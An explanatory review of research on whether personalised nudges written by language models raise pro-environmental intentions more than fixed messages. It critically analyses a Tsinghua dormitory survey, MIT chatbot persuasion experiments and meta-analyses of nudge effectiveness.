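# Do personalised nudges written by language models change pro-environmental intentions more than fixed ones?

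## Nudges, intentions and the comparison at issue

A nudge is a change in how someone presents options or information, meant to steer behaviour without banning any option or materially changing its cost. A tariff that supplies renewable electricity unless the customer opts out is a nudge, but a carbon tax is not, because it changes prices. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Public bodies and companies have since tried nudges in pensions, diets, organ donation and energy use, though critics call some of them manipulative.

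The home energy report is a common environmental example. A monthly report might compare a household's electricity use for November, say 310 kilowatt-hours, with the 270 that similar homes nearby used, and add a tip about washing clothes at a lower temperature. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied a programme by the company Opower that mailed such reports repeatedly to more than six million American households. Households cut their electricity use after the first letters and then slid back, and these swings shrank over time. When the letters stopped after two years, the effect faded by 10 to 20 percent a year.

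Such a letter is a static nudge, meaning that its designer fixes the wording and layout in advance and every household gets the same ones, apart from its own usage figures. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and generates new text in response to instructions. A personalised AI nudge is one that an LLM writes or designs for one person, using information about them. If an LLM were given the same 310 kilowatt-hours and told that the household rents, owns a tumble dryer and worries about bills, it might drop the washing tip and write about what the dryer costs to run. Since 2024 researchers have been testing whether such messages have more effect than fixed ones.

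Many of those tests measure pro-environmental intention rather than metered energy use. Pro-environmental intention is what a person says they are willing or planning to do for the environment. People usually report it on a numbered scale, for example by rating from 1 to 7 how likely they are to cut their electricity use next month. They often do less than they say they will, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap.

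### Arms, and what d measures

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which participants go into which group, or arm. A utility might toss a coin for each of 2,000 households to decide whether it gets the standard fixed letter or one written by an LLM. Because only chance separates the arms, they should be alike on average in income, insulation and concern for the climate, and a later difference too big to be due to chance must come from the letters. Comparing the LLM's letter with no letter would show whether it has any effect, but testing whether it has more effect than the fixed letter requires an arm that receives the fixed letter.

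To compare studies that count different things, researchers use the standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals scatter around their average. For example, in *Effectiveness and context dependency of social norm interventions*, Mundt, Batzke and colleagues (2024) put a sticker on the towel dispensers in a German university restroom, showing an environmentally conscious stick figure called Toni who takes only one paper towel, and removed it again after every 15 or so visitors. The 89 women with the sticker in front of them took 2.45 towels on average (standard deviation 1.33), while the 90 without it took 3.11 (1.42).

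Typical scatter = √((1.42² + 1.33²) / 2) = 1.38 towels

d = (3.11 − 2.45) / 1.38 = 0.48

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the counts followed a bell curve, a d of 0.48 would mean that about 68% of the women with the sticker took fewer towels than the average woman without it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can mislead, because anything that reduces the spread of scores inflates d. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post on the statistics of this literature, describes a cafeteria study in which larger portions had an effect of d = 3.08 on how much of the main dish people ate. Everyone who cleared the plate had the same score, so the standard deviation was small. For total calories in the meal, d was about 0.8. Effects on intention scales also need careful interpretation. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of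 1.5 points, a d of 0.3 is a difference of 0.45 points, and d alone can't be converted into kilowatt-hours.

### How well static nudges work

The usual starting point is *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pools 447 effects from 212 publications. It sorts nudges into three categories. Information nudges, such as labels and neighbour comparisons, change what people know when they choose. Structure nudges rearrange the options, for instance by making one the default. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already meant to do. The average effect across all nudges was d = 0.43 (corrected from 0.45), and structure nudges had the largest average effect.

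Publication bias makes nudges look more effective than they are. Teams may not write up nudges that fail, and a small study reaches statistical significance only when its effect happens to come out large. Mertens and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger effects, which is a sign of this bias. Their average effect fell to 0.31 if they assumed moderate bias and to 0.08 if they assumed severe bias, but they doubted the severe case and kept the uncorrected figure as their headline result.

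Two groups re-analysed the data within months. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, ran a set of correction models. Some models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and reweight the results accordingly. Others use the relationship between effect size and imprecision to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Maier and colleagues then averaged the models, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They put more emphasis on how much the effects vary. Even under severe bias, 95% of true effects would lie within 1.00 of 0.08, so some nudges may work very well and others may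 backfire.

Some syntheses deal specifically with climate behaviour. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist et al., 2023) pooled ten earlier meta-analyses covering 430 field studies, including studies of payments. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger et al., 2019) excluded incentives and found a very small effect. *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change* (van der Linden and Goldberg, 2020) used other estimators on the same data and found an effect at least twice as large. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov et al., May 2026) applied the model-averaging method to those data. A broader synthesis of nudges (Hu et al., 2025), summarised in *Emotion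 Beyond Bias*, covers 1,638 primary studies.

| Synthesis | What it pools | Average d, uncorrected | Average d, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| | Information nudges | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| | Environmental nudges | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Bergquist and colleagues | Climate interventions, including payments | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Hardaker and colleagues | Climate interventions without incentives | 0.09 | 0.00 |
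| | Neighbour comparisons only | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| | Defaults and similar nudges only | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Hu and colleagues, in *Emotion Beyond Bias* | Nudges in all domains | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.00, by method |

(Positive numbers mean change in the desired direction.)

The information row matters most for what follows, because energy reports are information nudges and so is most of what an LLM can write to a household. Maier and colleagues found that the data on information nudges were about 34 times as probable if the average effect is zero than if it is not. For all nudges together the ratio was close to one, which is no evidence either way and so does not show that nudges don't work.

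How far to trust the corrections is disputed. Replication Index objects that they assume true effects follow a bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so a curve centred near zero requires a great many unpublished negative results. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, a lopsided distribution also fits, and its average need not be zero. This objection is fair. The post also argues that the positive effects still average 0.26 in the model of Maier and colleagues, but this is weaker evidence because the positive half of any bell curve that wide and centred near zero averages about 0.25.

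Small studies may report bigger effects because of bias. Bergquist and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that small projects often work face to face with volunteers, while big ones post letters to people who never asked for them. If so, the correction for bias also removes part of a real effect. The zero that Hardaker and colleagues report depends on models that treat small-study effects as bias. When they left those models out, the average effect was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive.

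Large trials are less exposed to these problems. Mertens and colleagues cite one by Allcott with more than 600,000 American households, in which letters comparing households with their neighbours cut electricity use by 2% on average, about as much as a short-term price rise of 11 to 20%. In the 32 largest interventions that Bergquist and colleagues examined, the gain was about 2 percentage points, compared with 7 in their bias-corrected average. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full record of 126 trials by two nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments, so their average includes the failures. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, take-up rose by 1.4 percentage points in those trials and by 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. A static energy report therefore probably has a small effect.

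Small effects require large samples to detect. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a two-arm trial needs at least 40,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.028, the uncorrected average effect in the largest climate studies. By the same formula, detecting a true difference of 0.1 requires about 3,100 participants, and detecting one of 0.2 requires about 800.

### Why tailoring should help, and how it worked before language models

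Part of the spread in results comes from the setting. Toni the stick figure, which worked well in the university restroom, had no detectable effect on the use of plastic lids in a coffee shop. Part of the spread may also come from differences in what people already do, what stops them and what they care about. A tenant cannot insulate the walls, and a household that never uses a dryer gains nothing from advice about one. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small and varied with people's prior beliefs, and they were largely absent among climate sceptics.

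A fixed message can backfire. Mundt and colleagues describe the "boomerang effect", in which people who learn that they already do better than the norm relax their efforts. *Evaluating the effectiveness of behavioural nudges in reducing energy consumption* (Chen and Lotti, 2025), a small, non-randomised study of six London student buildings, found that fortnightly usage feedback alone was associated with higher consumption. According to CORDIS's *Nudging Europe's citizens towards energy efficiency*, the EU's NUDGE project responded to the complaint that energy campaigns are "one-size-fits-all" by drawing up user profiles for better tailoring. Its interactive nudges saved up to 4% in some settings but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some groups.

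For tailoring to work, people must differ in how they respond to messages, and the sender must know which message suits whom. Suppose half of all households would cut their use by 4% after a letter about money and ignore one about the climate, and the other half would do the opposite. Either letter, sent to everyone, saves 2% on average. Perfect matching saves 4%, but matching that is right six times in ten saves only 2.4%, and most trials would miss a gain of 0.4 percentage points. There are also barriers that no letter can remove. Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, argues that behavioural interventions achieve far more when combined with measures against the practical obstacles in a given context.

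Tailoring is much older than LLMs. The simplest form inserts figures into a template, as the energy report does. A more elaborate form uses rules to decide what each household sees. Chen and Lotti recount an experiment by Schultz and colleagues in which households saw their energy use beside their neighbours', with a positive emoticon if they were below average and a negative one if they were above. A utility can write hundreds of such rules (if the home has electric heating, print the thermostat tip), but somebody has to think of each case beforehand. A human energy adviser can tailor advice without such a list by looking at the boiler, asking who is at home during the day and finding out whether the landlord will pay for anything, but this takes hours per home. LLMs are attractive because they might give each household attention similar to an adviser's for about the price of a letter.

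### Five things that can differ

"Personalised AI nudge" covers a lot of ground. Set one beside the household's standard November letter and any of these may have changed:

- Extra advice. The old letter might give only figures, while the new one also suggests what to do about them. A printed leaflet could do that as well.
- Conversation. The household can ask questions, object and get an answer.
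- Personal details. The text takes account of the tumble dryer, the tenancy or the worry about bills.
- Framing or choice set. The LLM picks the argument (money, comfort, the children's future), or it selects which tariffs or products the household sees, and in what order.
- Updating over time. December's letter responds to what happened after November's, where a static one repeats its text around new figures.

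If a researcher has an LLM write a single message and sends it to everybody, that message is a static nudge, so AI authorship alone does not make a nudge personalised.

The five ingredients often occur together, and a study that changes several at once cannot show which one worked. A chatbot, for example, adds conversation, but people in conversation also volunteer details about themselves, and the replies usually contain advice. If one arm of a trial gets only usage figures and another gets the figures plus LLM-written tips about participants' own appliances, stronger intentions in the second arm could be due to the tips, the personal details or the longer letter. No later analysis can separate these effects, because nobody received one of the three without the others. A third arm with general tips from the same LLM would isolate the effect of the personal details. Testing every combination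 of the five ingredients would take 32 arms.

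## Adding AI-written suggestions to usage feedback: a survey of 1,416 students

Li, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, tested whether students at Tsinghua University in Beijing become more willing to save electricity and water when an LLM adds advice to a report of how much they use. In their abstract, they report that the nudge with AI suggestions did 88.6% better than the one without, which is an added gain of 0.14 points on a five-point scale. No group received ordinary fixed tips, so the survey can't show that the AI's advice did more than a printed leaflet would have.

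### The students and the three arms

In June 2024 student officials advertised the questionnaire on dormitory notice boards and in student groups on the messaging app WeChat, and participants could recruit others. Everyone who gave a valid response received an electronic payment worth $1.50 to $2.50. Of the 1,515 students who responded, Li and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks, contradicted themselves or finished implausibly fast, which left 1,416. About 37% were women and 56% were undergraduates. All were volunteers from one university, so they were not a random sample of its students.

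Two to four students share each dormitory room and its one electricity meter. The university gives every room a free electricity quota each semester, and when that runs out the residents have to pay for any more they use. Of the students surveyed, 89% said they already turned off the lights when they left, and 83% said they turned off the air conditioner. This limits how much advice about the easiest habits can add.

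As each student entered the survey, the platform randomly assigned them to one of three arms without telling them about the grouping. All students first answered the same questions about their backgrounds and their beliefs about saving water and energy, then saw different material depending on their arm.

| Arm | What the students saw | Average intention (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | Nothing about energy or water | 3.63 |
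| Usage statistics | An example report with current use, past use and a comparison with peers | 3.79 |
| Usage statistics plus AI suggestions | The same kind of report, with LLM-written tips and estimates of what they would save | 3.93 |

Students in all three arms then answered the question "What would be your intention to engage in the following behaviors?" The behaviours, each rated from 1 to 5, were reading the usage information, continuously paying attention to water and energy use in the dormitory, and adjusting one's habits to conserve. The control arm had no usage information to read, so only the last two items could apply to it.

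None of the reports used a student's real consumption. Students in both nudge arms looked at demonstrations and imagined receiving something similar every week, based on their own data. So nobody in the survey received a personalised AI nudge, and students in the third arm said how they would respond if they had such a service.

### Where the 88.6% comes from

The percentage follows from the three averages in the table:

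Gain from usage statistics = 3.79 − 3.63 = 0.16 points, which is 4.4% of 3.63

Gain from statistics plus AI suggestions = 3.93 − 3.63 = 0.30 points, which is 8.3% of 3.63

Added by the AI suggestions = 8.3% − 4.4% = 3.9%

3.9 / 4.4 = 88.6%

On average, the suggestions added almost as much as the statistics had, but this gain was only 0.14 points. It would take just 14 students in every 100 answering one step higher on every item, with the other 86 answering as before, to produce a gain of that size. The 18.0% increase mentioned in the abstract is the largest gain that a statistical model predicted for any single student.

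The ratio is also unstable because it divides one small number by another, so the gain in points is a much better guide. The same model, a causal forest, estimates the effect of a nudge by comparing similar students in different arms. It estimated the gain from usage statistics at 0.16 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) and the gain from statistics plus suggestions at 0.27 (0.19 to 0.34). The suggestions therefore added 0.11 points, which is 69% of the gain from statistics alone, down from 88.6%. If the total stayed at 0.27 but the gain from statistics were 0.10 points, which is still inside its interval, the suggestions would have added 170%. If it were 0.22, they would have added 23%.

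The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Across the three arms together, it was below 0.01. For each step, from no nudge to statistics and from statistics to suggestions, Li and colleagues report p = 0.05, which is at the threshold. The forest gives stronger evidence, since its estimate of 0.16 points has a standard error of 0.04, which would normally mean a p-value far below 0.001. Part of the mismatch may arise because the forest adjusts for students' backgrounds and earlier answers, while the pairwise tests don't.

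The supplement gives intervals only for comparisons with the control arm. If the three arms were similar in size and spread, the standard error for the difference between AI suggestions and plain statistics should also be about 0.04, which would put the added gain between 0.03 and 0.19 points.

If intention scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an assumed but ordinary value for ratings of this kind, the 0.14-point gain would be a Cohen's d of about 0.18, which is small by the usual convention. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 1,000 people across two arms. The survey was roughly the right size, since an even split would have put about 940 students in the two nudge arms.

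### Attention or habits?

The effects differed between the items that make up the average. According to Li and colleagues, usage statistics mainly raised willingness to pay attention to consumption (from 3.45 to 3.86), while the AI suggestions mainly raised willingness to adjust habits (from 3.68 to 3.80). This makes sense, because a meter reading draws attention to consumption and a tip proposes something to do. The pattern also favours the AI nudge, since the habit item is the closest of the three to saving water or electricity.

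However, students who saw no nudge may have been just as willing to change their habits as students who saw the AI suggestions. If the control arm's overall score of 3.63 is the plain average of the two items that applied to it, and the attention item averaged 3.45, then the habit item averaged 3.81, compared with 3.80 in the AI arm. The AI arm's advantage over no nudge would then come from the attention item, and perhaps partly from the item about reading reports.

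This reconstruction depends on how Li and colleagues calculated the overall score, and their wording doesn't make it entirely clear which arm the 3.68 belongs to. If 3.68 is the control arm's own average, then 3.63 can't be a plain average of the two items. But if the reconstruction is right, the 8.3% gain over no nudge is mostly a gain in willingness to monitor consumption. That would be unsurprising, because it is easier to agree to monitor your electricity use when the question includes the offer of a weekly report on it.

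Li and colleagues nevertheless multiply the university's total dormitory consumption by 8.3% to estimate yearly savings of 3.36 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and 0.11 million cubic metres of water. They extend the electricity estimate to every university in China and get 1.14 billion kilowatt-hours, enough for about 1.2 million residents. They attach the condition that students "could fully implement these conservation behaviors".

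The condition doesn't rescue the calculation, because a percentage of a rating is not a percentage of consumption. The scale runs from 1 to 5, but the same five answers could just as well carry the numbers 0 to 4. The control average would then be 2.63, the same gain of 0.30 points would be 11.4%, and the projected electricity saving would rise to 4.6 million kilowatt-hours without any student changing an answer. (The 88.6% survives this change, since it compares one gain with another.)

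### Why Li and colleagues think it worked

Li and colleagues explain the result with a structural equation model, a set of regression equations describing how several beliefs influence one another and ultimately an outcome. The model draws on two standard theories from psychology. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory treats self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a particular thing, as central. The theory of reasoned action, by Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, holds that attitudes shape intentions.

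In the model, self-efficacy influences outcome expectations (whether saving will do any good, and whether family and friends expect it) and perceived impediments (how hard it is to save in a dormitory). Both shape attitudes to conservation, which shape intentions. Neighbourhood perceptions (beliefs about how much roommates and others nearby conserve) can influence every other part of the model.

Li and colleagues fitted the model separately in each arm and compared the strength of the links. The link from neighbourhood perceptions to intentions was 0.21 with no nudge, 0.16 with usage statistics and 0.08 with AI suggestions. A value of 0.21 means that a student one standard deviation higher on neighbourhood perceptions was 0.21 standard deviations higher on intention, other things equal. The link from self-efficacy to attitudes was 0.13 with no nudge and 0.16 with AI suggestions, and the link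 from outcome expectations to attitudes was 0.69 and 0.71 in the same two arms. Perceived impediments had a slight negative link to attitudes with no nudge and no detectable link in the other two arms.

Li and colleagues offer an appealing explanation for these numbers. They argue that usage statistics work through comparison with other people, whereas tailored suggestions show students steps they can take themselves, so students rely less on what their roommates do and more on their own confidence and motives. They suggest that such motivation might last longer than the short-term changes that ordinary nudges tend to produce. The abstract even states that exposure to the AI nudges "enhances self-efficacy and outcome expectations".

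The survey cannot support that statement, because the students answered the questions on self-efficacy, outcome expectations, impediments, attitudes and neighbours before they saw any nudge. Li and colleagues themselves checked that these beliefs were similar across the three arms, as they should be after random assignment, and found no significant differences.

The order of the questions also undermines most of the comparison of links between arms. The links from self-efficacy, outcome expectations and impediments to attitudes, and from neighbourhood perceptions to the other beliefs, all connect answers that students gave before the arms differed in any way. Any difference between arms in these links must therefore be due to chance. That includes the difference in the average link from neighbourhood perceptions to the other beliefs, which was 0.31 in the control arm and 0.20 in the AI arm.

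The remaining links end in intention, which the students reported afterwards. The fall from 0.21 to 0.08 in the weight of neighbours could be a real effect of the nudges, but it is only slightly larger than the 0.11 difference that arose by chance, and Li and colleagues report no formal test of the difference between arms. They note that the link was significant in the control arm and not in the AI arm, but two estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold without differing reliably from each other. They also tested whether the questionnaire scales measured the same thing in each arm, but this doesn't show whether the links differ.

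With about 470 students per arm, each coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the difference between two arms has a standard error of roughly 0.07. The fall of 0.13 from the control arm to the AI arm is therefore of borderline significance. The fall of 0.08 from the statistics arm to the AI arm, which is the relevant comparison for the added suggestions, could easily be due to chance. The explanation of why the suggestions worked is therefore still a hypothesis, which a study could test by measuring self-efficacy after the nudge as well as before it.

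### The students ranked the AI's suggestions last

Li and colleagues also asked students to rank five kinds of content by how effective they thought each was. In the AI arm, 65.6% put the plain usage figures first. Comparisons with past use came second and comparisons with peers third. The tips and savings estimates, which only the AI arm received, came last, with average ranks of 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5.

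This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the suggestions produced the extra gain. Li and colleagues reply that the suggestions may have raised intentions without the students noticing, and they cite earlier work in which nudges worked unconsciously. They could be right, since people are often poor judges of what influences them. A simpler explanation is that students may rank the usage figures first because advice on saving makes little sense without them, yet still find the whole package more useful with the advice included. Students in the AI arm did rate their nudge more favourably overall, at 4.20 out of 5, compared with 4.02 among those who saw statistics alone.

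Still, the ranking counts somewhat against the idea that well-chosen tips produced the effect. If students had found the suggestions unusually apt, the ranking should have partly reflected that. But they had little chance to find them apt, because the tips were not based on their own use of showers and air conditioners. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about how students would rate advice that did fit them.

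### What else differed between the arms

The wording of the intention question also differed between the control and nudge arms. Control students read a lead-in that began "Following the current water and energy conservation promotion policies at the university". Students in both nudge arms instead imagined receiving weekly "information generated by large language models according to your usage statistics".

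The rise from 3.63 to 3.79 could therefore have several causes. One group described what it would do under existing policies and the other under a scheme that doesn't exist yet, which may have made its answers more optimistic. The students who saw usage statistics also read that an LLM had produced them. This arm is supposed to represent the traditional nudge, but traditional energy reports don't mention AI, and mentioning it could have raised or lowered the ratings.

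The comparison between the two nudge arms is cleaner because they shared the lead-in. But along with the suggestions, Li and colleagues gave students in the AI arm an explanation of how an LLM had generated the advice and customised it to individual characteristics. The higher ratings could come from the advice, the estimates of savings, the extra length, or the claim of customisation.

Telling people that something is personalised can have an effect of its own. Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, applied painful heat to the forearms of 85 healthy adults, with and without a machine that supposedly relieved pain but was actually a defunct stimulator with dials and flashing lights. Experimenters told one group that they had adjusted the machine to each person's genetics and physiology, and told the other only that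 it worked in general. The first group reported an 11% fall in pain intensity when the machine was on, compared with 3% in the second.

*Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (Webb, 2005) offers a closer parallel because it tested written advice. In what Webb called a placebo tailoring experiment, some smokers got booklets made to look personalised. They rated the content more highly and were more ready to quit than smokers who got standard booklets. Raising smokers' expectations of their materials also strengthened the outcomes.

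The experiments on pain and smoking both found that labelling something as personalised can change what people report, and the outcome at Tsinghua was a self-report that moved by 0.14 points. Both subjects are very different from dormitory electricity, and neither experiment shows that the same thing happened at Tsinghua. Students may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for, and explaining how clever the suggestions are makes guessing easier.

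### The missing arm: ordinary tips

The design's largest gap is that no group received usage statistics with fixed tips. Li and colleagues describe conservation tips as an existing kind of nudge content, usually standard advice for everyone, so the natural comparison for AI suggestions is a usage report with a standard list of tips, such as taking shorter showers and switching off the air conditioner when going out. Without that group, the rise from 3.79 to 3.93 shows at most that students respond more to usage statistics with advice than to usage statistics alone.

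Energy programmes have combined peer comparisons with saving tips for years. *Reducing energy and water use through information and social comparisons*, from the research network J-PAL, concludes that the combination consistently produces small savings in many settings. Opower's home energy reports, which saved about 2%, included both, as did the early Minnesota programme of these reports that Allcott evaluated in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*. Darandary's *Nudging the Kingdom's Kilowatts* describes a six-month trial of four kinds of message with 62,750 households in Saudi Arabia. Text messages that combined a peer comparison with saving tips produced the largest fall in monthly electricity use, about 2%. AI-written nudges need to outperform this kind of report before any improvement can be credited to the AI.

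There is some evidence that ordinary tips would not have raised intentions as much as the AI's did. In *Neighbors, Knowledge, and Nuggets*, Dolan and Metcalfe (2013) aimed to separate the effect of a social norm from the effect of knowing how to act on it. The norm cut energy use by around 6% whether or not households also received the information. If standard information adds so little, it is harder to argue that any leaflet could have produced the gain at Tsinghua.

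More specific content can also help. In *Disaggregate Consumption Feedback* (2025), Gerster, Andor and Goette compared households that saw their electricity use broken down by appliance with households that saw only the total. Those that saw the breakdown saved a further 5%. Researchers at KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, argue in *Tailored behavioral interventions can be best for energy efficiency* that tips based on a household's own consumption patterns would probably work better than generic messages. Li and colleagues likewise argue that because students use energy in different ways, advice based on a student's own usage can target the behaviour where that student could save the most.

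This is a reasonable argument for expecting tailored advice to work better, but the survey did not test it. These field studies measured consumption, and a student may rate a report more highly because it contains advice, even if that advice would not reduce consumption. The appliance breakdown also describes the household itself, whereas the students at Tsinghua saw an example, which is a poor way to test whether specific, accurate advice makes the difference.

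Some of the same researchers are more cautious in a later paper, *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They call the survey "vignette evidence", meaning that participants responded to a described situation, and acknowledge that their own field trial cannot separate the effects of the components of its AI nudge either.

### How much the result can bear

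Li and colleagues have good answers to some possible objections. The platform randomised each student individually, the arms were similar beforehand, and 1,416 people is a respectable sample. The researchers also ran a placebo test, shuffling the students' arm labels 10,000 times and repeating the analysis. The average effects were almost exactly zero, as they should be if the original differences came from the arms and not from a quirk of the method. None of this identifies which part of the AI arm raised the ratings, because that arm combined the tips, the estimates and the explanation of customisation.

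The first limitation the paper lists is the gap between virtual scenarios and real behaviour. It also notes that the study did not vary the frequency or medium of feedback, and could not check whether a nudge to save water and energy spills over into other environmental behaviour. It does not list the lack of an arm with fixed tips as a limitation.

Filling that gap would take at least two more groups. One would see usage statistics with a standard list of tips, matched to the AI's in length and estimated savings, to show whether the AI's advice beats ordinary advice. Another would see the same standard list but be told that an LLM had customised it, to show how much the label contributes. Students would also need to see suggestions based on their own data, not ones merely described as tailored, as in this survey.

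It would also take many more students. If ordinary tips had produced half of the 0.14 points, the AI's advantage over them would be 0.07 points, or a d of about 0.09 with the standard deviation of 0.8 assumed earlier. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 4,100 students across those two arms alone, more than four times as many as the two nudge arms had at Tsinghua.

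## Personalised chatbots compared with fixed statements

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports an MIT Media Lab experiment in which American adults either read a fixed statement about climate change and plastic or discussed the subject with an LLM chatbot. With some of the chatbot users, the chatbot first asked about their lives and then adapted its arguments. Participants' intentions barely changed, and there is very little evidence that personalisation helped. The same researchers did find a gain in another experiment, OceanChat, in which the chatbot played a whale, a jellyfish or a seahorse.

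### How the personalised chat worked

Doudkin and colleagues recruited 1,200 people aged 18 to 80 through the online platform CloudResearch, which balanced the sample on demographics and views about climate change. After excluding those who failed an attention check, rushed or left questions unanswered, they analysed the responses of 1,129. Everyone filled in a questionnaire before and after the intervention.

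Chance assigned each person to one of three formats. The static statement gave fixed information. The standard chat ran for up to five rounds, but the chatbot asked nothing about the person and kept to one line of persuasion throughout. The personalised chat had the same five-round limit and went like this:

1. In the first two rounds the chatbot asked for details such as age, hobbies, interests and where the person lived.
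2. It then asked what they thought about climate change and what stopped them from living more sustainably.
3. It used the remaining rounds to aim its arguments at those attitudes and obstacles.
4. It closed with a summary of the conversation and a call to action, as the standard chat also did.

For example, a keen hiker who found refillable products too expensive might have read about plastic on hiking trails and cheaper ways to avoid packaging.

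Each format came in four versions with different persuasion strategies. One prompted people to imagine their future selves, one appealed to right and wrong, one gave concrete steps, and the "freestyle" version left the approach to the LLM. The three formats and four strategies made 12 arms of about 94 people each.

This design separates two factors that other studies combine. Comparing the standard chat with the statement tests the effect of conversation, and comparing the two chats tests the effect of personal details. The second comparison is imperfect because the personalised chatbot was still asking about hobbies when the standard one was already making its argument, so people who got more personal attention also got less persuasion.

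### Intentions barely moved

The study measured nine outcomes. Three were about beliefs: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and psychological distance (how remote climate change feels). Four were about behaviour: reported use of single-use plastic, intentions to do more for the environment, a scale of "sustainable consumption", and a shopping task with six sustainable products and six others. The last two were willingness to share climate information and whether people shared the material they had just seen.

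Doudkin and colleagues rescaled the answers so that the top of each scale is 1. Average intention rose by 0.007 between the two questionnaires, or by 0.015 (from 0.705 to 0.720) after statistical adjustment. On the original five-point scale, that is a rise of between 0.03 and 0.08 points. Intentions started at about 3.5 out of 5, so they could have risen much more.

Two results among the human participants fell below the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. Future-self appeals in the personalised chat had an effect (p = 0.04), and the standard chat had an effect on sustainable consumption (p = 0.034).

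It is not entirely clear whether the future-self appeals affected intentions or product choices, because Doudkin and colleagues describe the outcome both ways. Product choices seem more likely, because the test statistic they report implies that the regression explained only about 3% of the variation between people. A regression that includes people's earlier intentions should explain most of the variation in their later ones, whereas the shopping task took place only once and had no earlier score to include. If the outcome was product choices, neither exception concerns intentions.

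Neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. Two chat formats and nine outcomes give 18 comparisons with the static statement. If the chats had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, and a 23% chance of two or more. The comparisons between strategies, and between particular combinations of strategy and format, add many more opportunities for false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so it would require p to be below 0.0056 even with only one test counted per outcome.

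The consumption result is also no evidence for personalisation, since it came from the standard chat. It was measured on the GREEN scale, which measures how much people value environmentally friendly products, not what they buy.

The experiment was reasonably large, so sample size alone is less likely to explain its lack of significant results. With about 375 people per format, a simple comparison of two formats has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2. Adjusting for people's earlier answers lowers the detectable difference, to about 0.12 if those answers explain two-thirds of the variation in later ones. The experiment would probably have detected a gain like the one the AI suggestions produced at Tsinghua, which was about 0.18 on the assumptions made earlier. The individual arms, with 94 people each, are far too small to distinguish one combination of strategy and format from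 another.

Argyle et al. (2025) found something similar in politics when they tested four kinds of AI-written persuasion on people who disagreed with the message. All four changed attitudes compared with a control group, but neither tailoring the message to a person's traits and beliefs nor letting them discuss it with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The MIT experiment had no group without a persuasive message, since the static statements used the same four strategies as the chats. It can therefore show that the chats added little to a statement, but not how much effect a statement has by itself.

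### OceanChat: conversations with sea creatures

*OceanChat* (Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes, 2025) recruited 900 people through the same platform and assigned them to three conditions. The first group read a short scientific text beside a picture of a marine animal. The second read a first-person story told by the animal, with an animated 3D model. The third got the same kind of story and the animated model, then chatted with the animal for three rounds.

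In the chat, an LLM (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) wrote replies of two or three sentences that responded to what the person had typed, added an anecdote from the ocean and ended with a question. Speech software gave each animal its own voice. After the third round, the animal made an urgent but hopeful appeal to protect the sea. The chatbot was not designed to collect personal details, so the study tested conversation more than personalisation.

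The table gives the estimated difference between the conversation and the scientific text on the nine outcomes, which were largely the same as in the other experiment.

| Outcome | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions (1 to 5) | 0.173 | below 0.001 |
| Choice of sustainable products | 0.342 | 0.031 |
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | 1.286 | 0.050 |
| Sustainable consumption scale (1 to 7) | 0.077 | 0.079 |
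| Sharing the material | 0.059 | 0.324 |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | 0.315 | 0.535 |
| Willingness to share climate information | 0.010 | 0.626 |
| Psychological distance (1 to 7) | 0.020 | 0.717 |
| Reported plastic use (1 to 5) | 0.018 | 0.741 |

Only the result for intentions passes the stricter threshold of 0.0056. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call their coefficients standardised, but a coefficient of 1.286 for belief in climate change makes sense only as points on the 100-point scale. The gain in intentions is therefore probably 0.17 points out of 5, close to the 0.14 points that the AI suggestions added at Tsinghua.

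The animal's story without the chat raised intentions by only 0.039 points over the scientific text (p = 0.315). Subtracting this from the conversation's estimate puts the conversation 0.13 points ahead of the static story. That difference is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The choice of species made no detectable difference to intentions.

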